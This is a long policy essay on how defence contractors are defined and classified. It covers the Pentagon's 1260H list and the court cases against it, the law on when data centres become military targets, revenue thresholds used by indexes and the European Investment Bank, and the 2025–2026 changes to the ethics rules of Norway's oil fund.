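Section 1260H of the United States defence act for 2021 requires the defence secretary to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" every year until the end of 2030. The government uses neither revenue nor dependence to decide which firms to list. A listed company can't win Pentagon or Homeland Security contracts or receive certain Energy Department funds.

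The company must operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, and must provide commercial services or manufacture, produce or export products. It must also meet one of two further conditions, the first of which is a link to the Chinese state. As Lawfare explained, the original law covered firms that were owned by, controlled by or acting for the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or another body under China's Central Military Commission. In 2024 Congress added firms affiliated with the PLA or with some civilian bodies, such as SASAC, the commission that manages the state's shareholdings.

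The other condition is being a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of using civilian companies and research to strengthen its armed forces. A firm can count as a contributor if it knowingly received help from a technology programme linked to military planning, has ties to the industry ministry, or is in a special enterprise zone. The 2024 changes added firms that the Chinese government has named a "Single Champion", an award for leaders in a narrow line of manufacturing.

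The Pentagon listed Tencent, which runs the WeChat messaging app and is one of the world's largest games companies, as a Chinese military company on 7 January 2025. Tencent called this a mistake and said it wasn't a military supplier. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gave the reason in June 2026, in a single sentence stating that Tencent is "indirectly affiliated with the PLA", with no details of the connection.

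The June list added 65 entities and removed 10, bringing the total to 188, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had announced a nearly identical list in February and then withdrawn it. The additions include Alibaba, Baidu and the electric car maker BYD. For both Alibaba and Baidu, the Pentagon cites an indirect affiliation with SASAC and an affiliation with the industry ministry. China Three Gorges, which runs hydroelectric dams, is on the list simply because SASAC owns and controls it.

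Supporters defend the Pentagon list's breadth because the Chinese policy they want to counter deliberately mixes civilian and military work. *Updated Pentagon List Targets China’s Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, called the list a warning shot at Beijing and Wall Street. In Tao (2026), *US judge’s halt to Pentagon's 'military company' label on WuXi AppTec*, from the state-run Global Times, a Chinese researcher accuses the Pentagon of listing companies first and looking for evidence later.

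Some American judges have shared part of that complaint. In June 2026 the Pentagon listed WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies, partly because it said SASAC indirectly owned the company. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked the listing on 7 August. His opinion, *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), compares the label to a scarlet letter. The Bureaucracy Times blog post *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026) reports that the Pentagon removed the company from the list in November under a court order. According to the post, officials had confused the share of a fund's money invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi that the fund owned.

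The share of its money that a fund puts into a company can differ greatly from the share of the company it owns. If a state fund with $2 billion invests 3% of its money, or $60 million, in a company worth $40 billion, it owns 0.15% of that company.

The drone maker DJI argued that the Pentagon had treated it unfairly, since Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell held the same Chinese technology award and weren't on the list. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) wrote for the appeals court that this didn't help DJI, because nothing suggested that the Pentagon had ever considered those companies. The court accepted that DJI was receiving Chinese government help. But the Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry, and the court held that the public record didn't support the finding that it did.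 The court sent the case back on 14 August. Government help alone therefore doesn't prove that a company is a military-civil fusion contributor.

Four days later the same court ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. DOD*, held that the Pentagon must normally show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it. DJI had lost a similar argument because it claimed the label had shut it out of its business, although it still led the market. Hesai succeeded by relying on its exclusion from government contracts. The court didn't decide whether Hesai belongs on the list.

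Alibaba is still contesting its place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. It sued in June, calling the label baseless (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba sues the Pentagon to get off its Chinese military companies list*). In October a California judge blocked a related rule that barred the Pentagon from dealing with firms whose lobbyists also work for Alibaba (Morningstar, 2026, *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge*), but Alibaba remained on the list.

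### The same test applied to American firms

Imagine that Beijing copied the American test and published a list of American military companies operating in China.

| Ground for listing | Chinese company listed on it | Closest American cases |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation with the armed forces | Tencent | Palantir, Microsoft, Google, Boeing |
| Help from a technology programme tied to military planning | Unitree, a robot maker | Google and OpenAI, through the Pentagon's $200 million AI awards |
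| State ownership | China Three Gorges | Intel, in which the US government took a stake of about 10% in 2025 |
| Licence for military production | Geosun, a navigation company | Boeing |

Microsoft and Boeing would almost certainly be on the list, since both do business in China and have large Pentagon contracts. Google would probably be on it too, because it sells advertising to Chinese exporters. Palantir might not be, because it says in its annual reports that it won't sell to the Chinese Communist Party or host its platforms in China, so it could fail the requirement to operate there. A test that includes Google but leaves out Palantir is not a good guide to which American firms are defence contractors.

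China's actual sanctions have been more precise. In December 2025 its foreign ministry sanctioned 20 American defence firms over arms sales to Taiwan, including Boeing's operation in St Louis, which makes fighter jets. Chinese airlines could still buy Boeing airliners.

Washington has reasons to judge Chinese firms by a different standard. The list exists to protect American buyers and warn investors about a rival power, and an American firm that helps the American army isn't that kind of threat. This is a good reason for the list, but it also means that the label describes a security risk to the United States, which is different from being an arms supplier.

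Another argument is that Chinese companies can't refuse their government. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, while Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and took it to court. The difference is real but smaller than it sounds, because the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing, and American law can also compel firms to hand over foreigners' communications or give priority to defence orders.

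American contracts are mostly public and Chinese ones often aren't, so officials judging Chinese firms have to rely on ownership, awards and addresses. That may justify using these indirect signs, but they can still be wrong, as the WuXi case showed. SIPRI's 2024 ranking included Chinese arms groups such as AVIC and Norinco, which are also on the Pentagon's list, but not Tencent or Alibaba.

### When a data centre becomes a military target

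Military dependence on a firm can put the firm's buildings in danger. Under the First Additional Protocol, a data centre becomes a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Suppose a data centre has 40 halls of servers, and one of them runs an army's targeting software. The building's use then contributes to military action. But if the software would restart in another city within minutes, destroying the building might gain the attacker nothing, in which case the building would fail the second part of the test. If the army has no backup, the building probably passes both parts, even though the other 39 halls serve banks and hospitals.

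The attacker still has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage and call off the attack if the harm would be excessive. It must also choose a less harmful method where it can, such as cutting one cable. Lawyers disagree about how far to count indirect harm, for example to patients whose hospital loses its records. If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian building is helping the military, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that it isn't.

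The United States and Iran never ratified the protocol, but the basic test is widely accepted as binding on all states. The United States reads the test more broadly than most, to include objects that sustain a war effort, which could cover an industry that pays for the war. Many other governments and the Red Cross require a closer connection to the fighting.

The law classifies individual objects, not whole companies, because an attack hits a particular place. A company has offices, warehouses and staff in dozens of countries, most of them unconnected with any war. If being a defence contractor made the whole company a target, an attacker could lawfully bomb its payroll office. Its employees are civilians, and lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Munitions workers risk dying in an attack on their factory, but an enemy may not target them at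 home.

During the 2026 Iran war, Amazon's cloud division confirmed that on 1 March drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike close to another in Bahrain had damaged it. Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC all reported the attacks. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused further damage. Banks and payment apps in the Gulf had outages, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. Later that month, it reported another disruption in Bahrain from drone activity.

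Iran's Fars news agency said that the Bahrain strike was meant to establish the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. If that was the real purpose, it reverses the order the law requires, because an attacker must have good reason to believe that a building is helping the enemy before attacking it. Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon aren't enough to meet that test either. It depends on what those particular buildings were doing in March 2026, and neither side published evidence about that.

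Later in March, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of offices and facilities belonging to American technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Palantir, as possible targets. Classifying sites by company has no legal weight, so an office that sells advertising doesn't become a military objective just because the same firm's AI runs on a classified network.

Governments can make such attacks easier to judge by separating military from civilian computing. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund government-owned data centres that contractors would run, partly because it can't train AI models on classified data in commercial facilities. There would be much less dispute about whether an enemy could lawfully attack such a building, and an attack would disrupt fewer civilian services.

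## Setting a rule that gives a yes or a no

A fund manager or lender usually needs one answer for a whole company, whereas an attacker has to judge each building separately. The evidence on revenue, contracts, products, use and dependence rarely all supports the same answer, so someone has to decide which evidence counts and how much is enough.

Four kinds of rule are common. The first sets a minimum share of revenue from military work, and the second sets a minimum sum of military revenue. The third lists products that a firm must not make, and the fourth depends on someone's judgement of how the firm behaves. Index providers like the first two because they need only arithmetic once the revenue figures exist. Judging conduct takes much more work, and the people who do it have to defend their decisions afterwards.

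### Percentages and sums, tested on SIPRI's 2024 table

Scarazzato and colleagues give a military share for 95 of the hundred largest arms companies in 2024. How many of them count as defence contractors depends heavily on the cut-off.

| Minimum military share | Companies that count, out of 95 | Just in | Just out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53 | SAIC (52%), Thales (53%), RTX (54%) | Boeing (46%) |
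| 20% | 77 | Oshkosh (20%) | Kawasaki Heavy Industries (19%) |
| 10% | 89 | Bechtel (11%) | Fujitsu (9.3%) |
| 5% | 94 | Mitsubishi Electric (5.1%), ThyssenKrupp (6.0%) | CNNC (4.3%) |

If a defence contractor must get at least 50% of its revenue from arms, RTX is one and Boeing isn't. Both sell to airlines as well as armed forces, and both are among the six largest arms companies in the world. Ultra Electronics, the smallest of the hundred companies by arms revenue, qualifies with a share of 86%, although Boeing's arms revenue was nearly 30 times as large. The rule excludes 42 of the hundred, which together had $217 billion of arms revenue, about a third of the total.

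A 5% cut-off fixes that and includes Fujitsu, but it also includes ThyssenKrupp, a German industrial group best known for steel. ThyssenKrupp's military revenue comes mainly from its warship and submarine business, which it listed separately on the stock market in October 2025 while keeping a 51% stake. An investor who objects to submarines could now avoid only the shipbuilder, or avoid both companies because ThyssenKrupp is still the majority owner.

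The 5% row also makes a low cut-off look more harmless than it is. SIPRI's table contains only the hundred largest arms companies, so a firm with a tiny military share can appear in it only if it is huge. A 5% rule applied to every listed company would also catch many small suppliers of electronics, metal parts and cleaning services, depending on what counted as military revenue.

A minimum sum has the opposite bias. If the minimum is $5 billion of arms revenue, 32 companies count, including Boeing, Airbus and Hanwha, a South Korean conglomerate with a military share of 12%. KNDS, a tank maker that earns all its revenue from arms, doesn't count because its revenue was only $4.1 billion. Inflation also makes a fixed sum easier to reach every year. At 3% inflation, $5 billion in 2024 would be equivalent to $6.7 billion in 2034.

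It helps to combine the two tests and count any company that passes either the 50% test or the $5 billion test. This rule includes 66 of the hundred, among them Boeing, KNDS and Ultra Electronics. GE Aerospace still falls short at $4.89 billion, but any numerical cutoff will produce near misses like this.

Norway's state investment fund can exclude a mining company that gets at least 30% of its income from coal for power stations or digs up more than 20 million tonnes of it a year. The second test covers mining groups that produce a lot of coal but earn so much from copper and iron ore that coal is less than 30% of their income. An arms rule based only on percentages could similarly miss large software firms with substantial military sales, since $3 billion of such sales is around 1% of Microsoft's revenue.

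### How stock indexes classify Palantir

MSCI and Standard & Poor's developed an industry classification that puts every company in exactly one category. Analysts mainly consider the source of most of a firm's revenue, but also its earnings and how the market sees it. The aerospace and defence category covers makers of equipment, parts and products. The application software category covers makers of specialised programs, whoever buys them. Palantir sells programs, so it would probably stay in the software category even if all its customers were armies.

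This puts some companies in odd categories. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras mostly for police forces, is in aerospace and defence, though SIPRI doesn't count sales to the police. Leidos is under business support services, though 56% of its revenue came from arms in 2024. The system is good for comparing companies with similar costs and competitors, which is what most investors want from it, but it was never a way to identify who supplies armed forces.

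Some funds specialise in defence companies. The Global X Defense Tech ETF, an American fund, follows an index of companies that earn at least half their revenue from cybersecurity, defence technology or military systems. VanEck's European defence fund follows a MarketVector index whose companies must earn at least half their revenue from the military or defence industries. Palantir was among the largest holdings of both funds in 2025.

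SIPRI estimated that about 30% of Palantir's revenue that year was military, which would fail a 50% test. All its government customers together brought in 54%, which would pass. The index providers may therefore be counting sales to health agencies and police forces as defence, or using a broader definition of defence technology that includes most of what Palantir makes. Whether Palantir passes a 50% rule depends entirely on which sales count as defence.

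MarketVector's index requires a company to get 50% of its revenue from defence to join but only 25% to stay, an approach that would improve many other rules. On SIPRI's figures, Boeing would have qualified in 2020 and still been in the index in 2025, whereas a single 50% threshold would have removed it. The drawback is that two companies that both get 40% of their revenue from defence can be classified differently because of their shares in earlier years.

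Funds that promise to avoid arms tend to set a low limit, often 5% or 10%, because their clients don't want to find arms makers in the portfolio. Funds that want to own arms makers set a much higher one, because their clients don't want to pay for businesses that have little to do with arms.

### Why the European Investment Bank dropped its 50% rule

The European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, used to lend to a dual-use project only if the borrower expected more than half the revenue to come from civilian use. The bank dropped this requirement in May 2024.

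Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine convinced EU governments that Europe needed to produce more military equipment, and in March 2024 their leaders asked the bank to adapt its lending to the defence industry and reconsider its definition of dual-use goods. The bank said that dropping the test would speed up investment, and it had €6 billion available for security and defence projects.

The test also suited young companies poorly because it depended on a forecast. Suppose a start-up with a sensor that finds buried metal expects €3 million from armies and €2 million from builders. Civilian revenue is 40% of the total, so the bank refuses. If the start-up raises its forecast for builders to €4 million, the civilian share becomes 57% and the project qualifies with the same sensor. The start-up would also have had an incentive to be optimistic about sales to builders.

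Without the 50% rule, the bank could lend to a project with any real civilian use, however small, but it kept a list of things it wouldn't finance, including weapons and ammunition. In March 2025 it opened its lending to purely military projects, though weapons and ammunition stayed on the list. In about a year, the bank had moved from a percentage test to a list of excluded products.

Under the bank's new rule, a drone maker that sells 99 drones to an army and one to a farmer might be able to call its product dual-use, so the bank has to judge whether the farmer is a real market. The old rule also required judgement, because somebody had to decide whether to believe the forecast. The change doesn't show whether the borrowers are defence contractors. The bank made it because its owners wanted more defence projects financed.

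### Norway's rules on products and conduct

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the Oil Fund, invests the country's petroleum income. It was worth $2.2 trillion in February 2026, according to Reuters' *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* (2026), and more than half of it is invested in the United States. The central bank, Norges Bank, manages the fund. Until November 2025, a separate Council on Ethics, whose members the government appoints, recommended which companies to exclude, and the bank decided.

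The council used two sets of criteria, which an earlier committee on the fund's ethics had set out (Etikkutvalget for SPU, 2020). The product criteria cover certain weapons, tobacco and coal. The conduct criteria cover human rights, war and conflict, environmental damage, climate, corruption and other particularly serious breaches of ethical norms. If the grounds for exclusion were uncertain, the bank could put a company under observation.

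The weapons on the product list are those that violate basic humanitarian principles in normal use, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines. Fighter jets, tanks and artillery aren't on the list. Rheinmetall can therefore be in the fund although it earns most of its revenue from arms, while Boeing has been excluded since January 2006 because of its work on nuclear missiles. The share of Boeing's business that is military doesn't affect its exclusion, so selling more airliners couldn't reverse it.

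A product list is clear and hard to manipulate, but it goes out of date. The 2020 committee wanted to add lethal autonomous weapons, which choose to use force without direct human control. It argued that such weapons make it unclear who is responsible, according to a summary on Regjeringen, the Norwegian government's website. The list Norway later adopted doesn't include them. Cloud computing and general AI models aren't on it either, and it's hard to see how they could be, since the normal use of a cloud service is storing files.

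The fund could therefore exclude a software firm for military work only under the conduct criteria, which apply when there is an unacceptable risk that the company contributes to serious violations or is responsible for them. One criterion covers selling weapons to states that use them in serious and systematic breach of the laws of war. A translation service isn't a weapon, so the council would more likely have considered the criteria on human rights or the rights of individuals in war.

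The fund had already applied the conduct criteria to a general-purpose product. On 25 August 2025 it announced that it was excluding the American machinery company Caterpillar, along with five Israeli companies. *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk* (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026) reports that Caterpillar bulldozers had been used to demolish homes in Gaza. Caterpillar's main business is construction and mining machines, so a rule based on revenue or on a list of weapons would almost certainly not have excluded it.

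Investors with similar conduct rules can also reach different answers. In October 2024 Storebrand, a private Norwegian asset manager, sold its Palantir shares, worth about $24 million, because of concern that the firm's work for Israel could involve it in violations of international law. Norway's state fund, which has broadly similar principles, did not exclude Palantir. Neither decision was obviously a mistake, since people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a risk is "unacceptable".

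### The pause of November 2025

The American government reacted sharply to the Caterpillar decision, and Senator Lindsey Graham suggested tariffs and visa refusals. Ten weeks later, on 4 November 2025, Norway's parliament backed a proposal to stop ethical exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules. Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Pension Giant’s ‘Ethical’ Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament* quotes the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, on the need to "find a balance between the principles the fund is meant to uphold".

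Fear that the fund would have to sell its shares in large technology firms was a big part of the reasoning. In the summer of 2025 the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories named Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Palantir among companies she accused of profiting from Israel's conduct. Reports about intercepted calls on Azure followed. Stoltenberg warned that the existing guidelines could force the fund out of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. The committee's mandate made the same point in general terms, saying that if the fund couldn't own the world's largest companies, it would find it harder to remain a global index fund, which holds a slice of nearly everything.

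The fear was reasonable, because if a company could be complicit in what a buyer did with its bulldozers, the same argument might apply to a company that stored or translated recordings. But the council had made no public recommendation against any of the three technology firms, so parliament acted in anticipation of a decision that might never have come.

The finance ministry cared more about Microsoft than about Caterpillar because Microsoft was a much larger share of the fund. Suppose a $2.2 trillion fund sells a technology company that makes up 3% of it. If that company's shares then do 20 percentage points better than everything else over a year, the fund misses out on about $13 billion. For a company that makes up 0.1%, roughly Caterpillar's share, the figure is $0.4 billion. Exclusion adds risk, not a certain loss, because the fund would gain the same amounts if the shares did worse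 by the same margin. Still, *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026) describes the Norwegian welfare state as entirely dependent on the fund's returns, and a government in that position will be nervous about a risk of this size.

There was also a diplomatic argument. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's white paper *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) gives the government's view that others may mistake the fund's decisions for foreign policy and react accordingly.

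The council (Etikkrådet in Norwegian) kept working during the pause. It explains in its *Årsmelding 2025* that it still passes information on companies to Norges Bank under the same criteria as before, but no longer advises the bank to exclude a company or put it under observation. In its *Virksomhetsplan for 2026* (2026), it promises risk assessments much like the old recommendations. The bank then decides how to raise the matter with the company.

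Critics still saw a drastic change. A report for LO, Norway's trade union confederation, called it the largest since 2004. One council member, Cecilie Hellestveit, resigned over the pause and told Wergeland and Lydersen that the open model had been a great success over 20 years. Bjørnar Moxnes of the left-wing Red party complained that the value of the fund's Israeli shares had grown twice as fast as the rest of the fund in the first half of 2026. Rising share prices caused that growth, and the fund had reduced the number of Israeli companies it held shares in since the summer of 2025. Moxnes also complained, correctly, that the council could no longer recommend selling its shares in any of them.

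### The Microsoft votes

While exclusion was on hold, the fund could still talk to companies and vote its shares. In mid-2025 it owned about 1.35% of Microsoft, a stake of around $50 billion, so its votes were worth watching at the company's annual meeting on 5 December.

In a proposal about the Azure dispute, shareholders had asked Microsoft to report on how well its human rights checks prevent customers from misusing its cloud and AI products. Microsoft's board opposed the proposal, the fund reportedly voted against it, and it failed.

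That vote looks odd because the fund had said before the meeting that it would support another proposal the board also opposed, asking Microsoft to report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems. The fund also said it would vote against re-electing Satya Nadella as chairman of the board. So it was willing to oppose Microsoft's management on human rights, though not on every request.

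A shareholder may vote against a report because they think the company's own review is enough or the proposal is badly worded, so the vote isn't a finding that the company behaved well. Supporters of exclusion can fairly reply that this is the trouble with relying on votes. When the fund excluded a company, the council published its reasons and anyone could argue with them. The public learns much less about the reasons for a vote on a resolution that someone else wrote.

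### What the committee proposed in October 2026

The government appointed the review committee on 7 November 2025 and received its report on 15 October 2026, according to the committee's official page, Regjeringen's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026). Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, chaired the nine-member committee. Its report is NOU 2026: 11, *En ansvarlig, finansiell forvaltning* ("Responsible Financial Management").

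Under the committee's proposal, the council would stay independent and keep assessing the risk of serious ethical breaches, but Norges Bank would decide how to respond. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), where one committee member is a professor, describes the general rule. The bank would first try to influence the company as an owner, and could exclude it if that failed. It would still publish the names of excluded companies and the reasons. The committee also wants the bank to rehearse for wars so that it can react quickly when a conflict escalates.

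Three of the other proposals matter directly for software firms and arms makers.

#### Generic products

Under the first proposal, selling a generic product would normally not be grounds for exclusion, even if the customer used it for serious violations. This summary comes from *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* (Schjerva 2026), a critical opinion piece by a consultant.

The argument for this rule is that a firm with millions of customers can't answer for all of them. Every army buys trucks, computers and electricity, and if each of those sales could make the seller complicit, the fund would have to exclude a large part of the market or pick a few sellers arbitrarily. The rule would also suit outsiders, who can find out that a product is on sale to everybody much more easily than what an intelligence unit did with it.

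The objection to the proposal is that it may protect companies in the most serious cases. A bulldozer is a very generic machine, so the proposal would probably have made the Caterpillar exclusion much harder to justify. The committee's word "normally" allows exceptions, but the council would have to argue for each one.

The result would also depend heavily on what "generic" means for a cloud service. Storage on Azure is generic if anyone can rent it. But if Microsoft engineers did customise a separate area for Unit 8200, as +972 Magazine reported, a council member could argue that the service was no longer generic, just as a tuned AI model is not quite the model that banks buy. A company that wanted to stay safe under this rule would have an incentive to sell the standard product and ask few questions, even though human rights checks are meant to make companies ask more.

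#### Keeping the fund diversified

The second proposal would have Norges Bank consider, before excluding a company, whether the fund could remain broad, global and diversified without it. Schjerva calls the result "too big to exclude". A few American technology companies make up a growing share of the world's stock markets, so excluding one of them would change the fund far more than excluding a mid-sized manufacturer. The committee doesn't specify how large a company must be for this to matter, so the bank would have wide discretion.

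Schjerva worries that the fund would apply one set of ethics to companies it can do without and another to those it can't. The more market power a company has, the more important it is to hold it to account, but the harder it would be for the fund to use its strongest measure. A similar worry applies to powerful countries. The committee cites the American reaction over Caterpillar as an example of how exclusions can provoke governments and, in the worst case, threaten the fund's access to markets. Schjerva replies that a successful threat will encourage more threats. A foreign government might not have to carry out its threat if Norges Bank believed it.

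Defenders of the proposal can reasonably reply that the fund exists to pay for pensions, that people not yet born also have a claim on it, and that Parliament never asked it to give up index investing for the sake of ethics. The bank could still put some pressure on the largest companies by voting and negotiating, since they will at least meet with a shareholder that has $50 billion at stake.

Whether that answer is good enough depends on what exclusion is for. The 2020 committee said the guidelines were meant to avoid investment in companies that cause or contribute to serious ethical violations. On that view, a company's size is no reason to keep it, since owning $50 billion of a company involves the fund in its conduct more deeply than owning $50 million. If the purpose is to change how companies behave, keeping the shares and voting them may well achieve more than selling them to someone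 who doesn't care. The 2026 committee wants the fund to be a responsible financial investor first and also to try to avoid serious breaches, so it has to weigh the two aims against each other, and the larger the company, the more the fund gives up financially by excluding it.

The Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance has a similar complaint. It thinks letting financial concerns override ethical ones would also weaken the fund's climate requirements (Tveitdal 2026, *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*).

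#### Nuclear weapons producers

The third proposal would keep the ban on companies that make nuclear weapons, except for those based in a country that is both a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and an ally of Norway. Only the United States, Britain and France qualify. Boeing could return to the fund after 20 years, while a Chinese company doing the same work would remain excluded.

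News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026) reports that Stoltenberg, who used to lead NATO, called it a paradox that Norway relies on the alliance's nuclear weapons while its oil fund can't invest in the firms that make them credible. The article also reports a blunter objection from Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party, who finds it meaningless to refuse shares in British, French and American companies from which Norway buys its defence equipment.

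The proposal met loud opposition. The Red Cross called it a life-threatening signal, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026). Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left Party, said the world needed nuclear disarmament, "not more investment in weapons of mass destruction". Some critics came from Stoltenberg's own Labour Party, including the leader of its youth wing.

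The proposal is easy to apply but changes the logic of the product list. Nuclear weapons were on it because of what they do to people in normal use, which is the same whoever owns them. Once the owner's alliances matter, the list is partly a judgement of the customer. Supporters can answer that the weapon's purpose is deterrence, and that an ally's deterrent protects Norway. That is a serious argument about defence policy, but it would also justify an exception for cluster munitions if an ally thought they deterred anyone, and the committee made its exception only for nuclear weapons.

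The proposals now go out for consultation before the government puts forward its own version. Stoltenberg has told LO that a new framework will take effect in 2027 and build on the UN's principles on business and human rights and the OECD's guidelines for companies. The minority Labour government needs the Greens and the Socialist Left Party to pass its budget, and both have attacked the nuclear exception.
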